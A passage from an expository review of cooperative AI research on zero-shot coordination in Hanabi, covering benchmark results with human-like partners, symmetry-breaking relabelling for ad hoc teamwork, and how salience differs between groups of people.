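| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
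| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to imitation | Whole collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Fictitious co-play trains one agent with many self-play partners. Here, the partners came from 36 runs saved at four stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training in Hanabi and played only 100 games.

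In the two-player game, the best response to imitation outperformed off-belief learning only when it was built from the whole collection, which has 54 times as many games as the released set. In the three-player game, which was not tested with an off-belief agent, the released set produced a much weaker partner than the whole collection did.

The methods fail in different ways, which the averages don't show. Other-play's median score in the two-player game was 19, well above its mean of 13.91, so it evidently did well in many games and lost all its lives in others.

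The challenge also tests how well agents predict the next move in human games, and the results are almost unrelated to the scores. Imitation alone made the best predictions but was the worst partner. The best response to imitation was among the worst at prediction, but in the two-player game it was the best partner of the methods that used the released games. It needs to respond well to a person without having to play like one, so an agent can learn what its partners find salient without treating the same things as salient itself.

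The released games include only those in which the team scored at least 13 and did not lose all its lives. Their average score is above 23, compared with 18.52 in the collection that Fukushima and Puphal studied from the same website. This bias may have hurt the methods that learned from the released games, because the games contain few serious misunderstandings and so offer little chance to learn how people recover from one.

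The hidden partners also represent one community, since all the games follow the H-Group conventions, which Hanab.live players teach each other. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still leaves plenty of variety, because players mix the strategies in different ways and differ in skill. In the two-player game, the partners' top choice matched the human move 63% of the time, and they gave hints about as often as people did. But the researchers acknowledge that the real test would be having people play with these agents, which they had not yet done.

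### Preparing for every colour code

The methods so far all try to settle in advance which differences a partner will use. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead train an agent to find out during play. They pair it with already trained agents that have their own conventions, and show it a relabelled copy of the game each time. If a partner uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", the learning agent might see that hint as red in one game, blue in the next and green in another. In Hanabi, this can make one partner look like as many as 120 different ones.

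Other-play uses the same relabelling to remove colour codes. Here the partners have finished training and keep their codes, so the learning agent benefits from recognising them.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a two-round game with ten equal levers. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The learning agent trains with five partners, each of which always pulls its own lever. Without relabelling, it guesses among those five levers in the first round and copies its partner in the second, scoring an average of $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$. With a test group that covers all ten levers, it scores only $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, because it has never learned to copy a partner who pulls one of the other five. Relabelling exposes it to all ten levers during training, and it then scores $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ on average with every partner.

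In Hanabi, the researchers trained agents with partners from the Simplified Action Decoder and from independent Q-learning. Relabelling helped with new partners from the same source in every case. The biggest gain came with six Simplified Action Decoder partners, where the average score rose from 13.09 to 15.40. Training with eleven partners without relabelling gave a similar average of 14.69.

However, the agents mostly learned to give fewer colour hints rather than to read colour codes. A colour hint might set off an unexpected reaction, so they used other hints instead. This made them better partners for other-play agents too. But the agents that had trained with Simplified Action Decoder partners, which use colours arbitrarily, did worse with off-belief agents as a result, because off-belief agents use colours literally and rely on knowing the colour of about 65% of the cards they play.

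Relabelling also treats all versions of a convention as equally common, though among people they often aren't. Hammond and colleagues give the example of someone directing traffic who doesn't know which colour makes drivers stop and practises with drivers who stop at every colour in turn. Real drivers nearly all stop at red. In the two-round game, if 60% of partners pulled a red lever, an agent that started with red and then copied its partner would earn 1.6, while the agent trained on relabelled partners would earn 1.1. This loss occurs only once, so it matters less in a longer game.

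To judge beforehand whether relabelling is worthwhile, Hammond and colleagues measure how much it changes the scores of pairs in the training group:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|J(\pi_1, \pi_2) - J(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2)\big|.$$

The average is over pairs of policies and relabellings $\phi$. It was high for the two groups they trained with and low for agents from other-play and off-belief learning. Applying it to the human-like partners from the 2025 challenge would help show whether people on Hanab.live have habits tied to particular colours.

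### When groups notice different things

All of these methods can fail if the two parties notice different things or interpret the same thing differently. Students in Amsterdam and Nottingham seemed to reason differently about which city to choose. The 2022 results for Hanabi experts and non-experts suggest that groups of players differ even within one game. An agent that has learned what "people" find salient has learned only about the people in its data or the people its designers had in mind.

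One reply is to use only associations that vary little between people. Ma and colleagues mention that people tend to call a jagged shape "kiki" and a curvy one "bouba". This holds across languages and cultures, and even in young children. Similarity may be just as widely understood. They contrast similarity with the word for a heart and the side of the road to drive on, which differ between Japan and the United States and can't be worked out by reasoning. But their evidence that people match similar cards comes from ten students, and both players in Hint-Guess see only two features per card. Outside the game, one person may match objects by colour and another by shape.

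Training on data from the partner's group can also work well, as the 2025 results show. But the designer has to know which group the partner will come from and have many of its games. The challenge draws its training games and its test partners from the same community, so a high score doesn't show how an agent would do with other groups. Someone could test this by pairing the same agents with players from another website who have never learned the H-Group conventions.

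If the parties can communicate beforehand, they can avoid the problem by stating their conventions, as Hu and Sadigh's participants found. If they can't, an agent can watch its partner and adapt, provided early mistakes do little harm. In Hanabi a team loses after three mistakes, which probably explains why Hammond and colleagues' agents learned to avoid colour hints. An agent can also fall back on actions that don't depend on any convention, as Hayler and colleagues recommend for language models in their coordination-friendly definitions.

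A difference can be worth keeping even if only some people notice it. In Hint-Guess, agents that use similarity score 0.77 with each other and about zero with agents that do the opposite, while guessing at random earns 0.28. If partners are a mix of the two kinds, using similarity beats random guessing when at least 37% of them also use it. In Cat and Dog, where a safe option is available and a wrong guess is heavily penalized, Bob has to read the signal correctly more than 75% of the time for it to be worth using. An association that 60% of partners share would therefore be useful in Hint-Guess but not in Cat and Dog.
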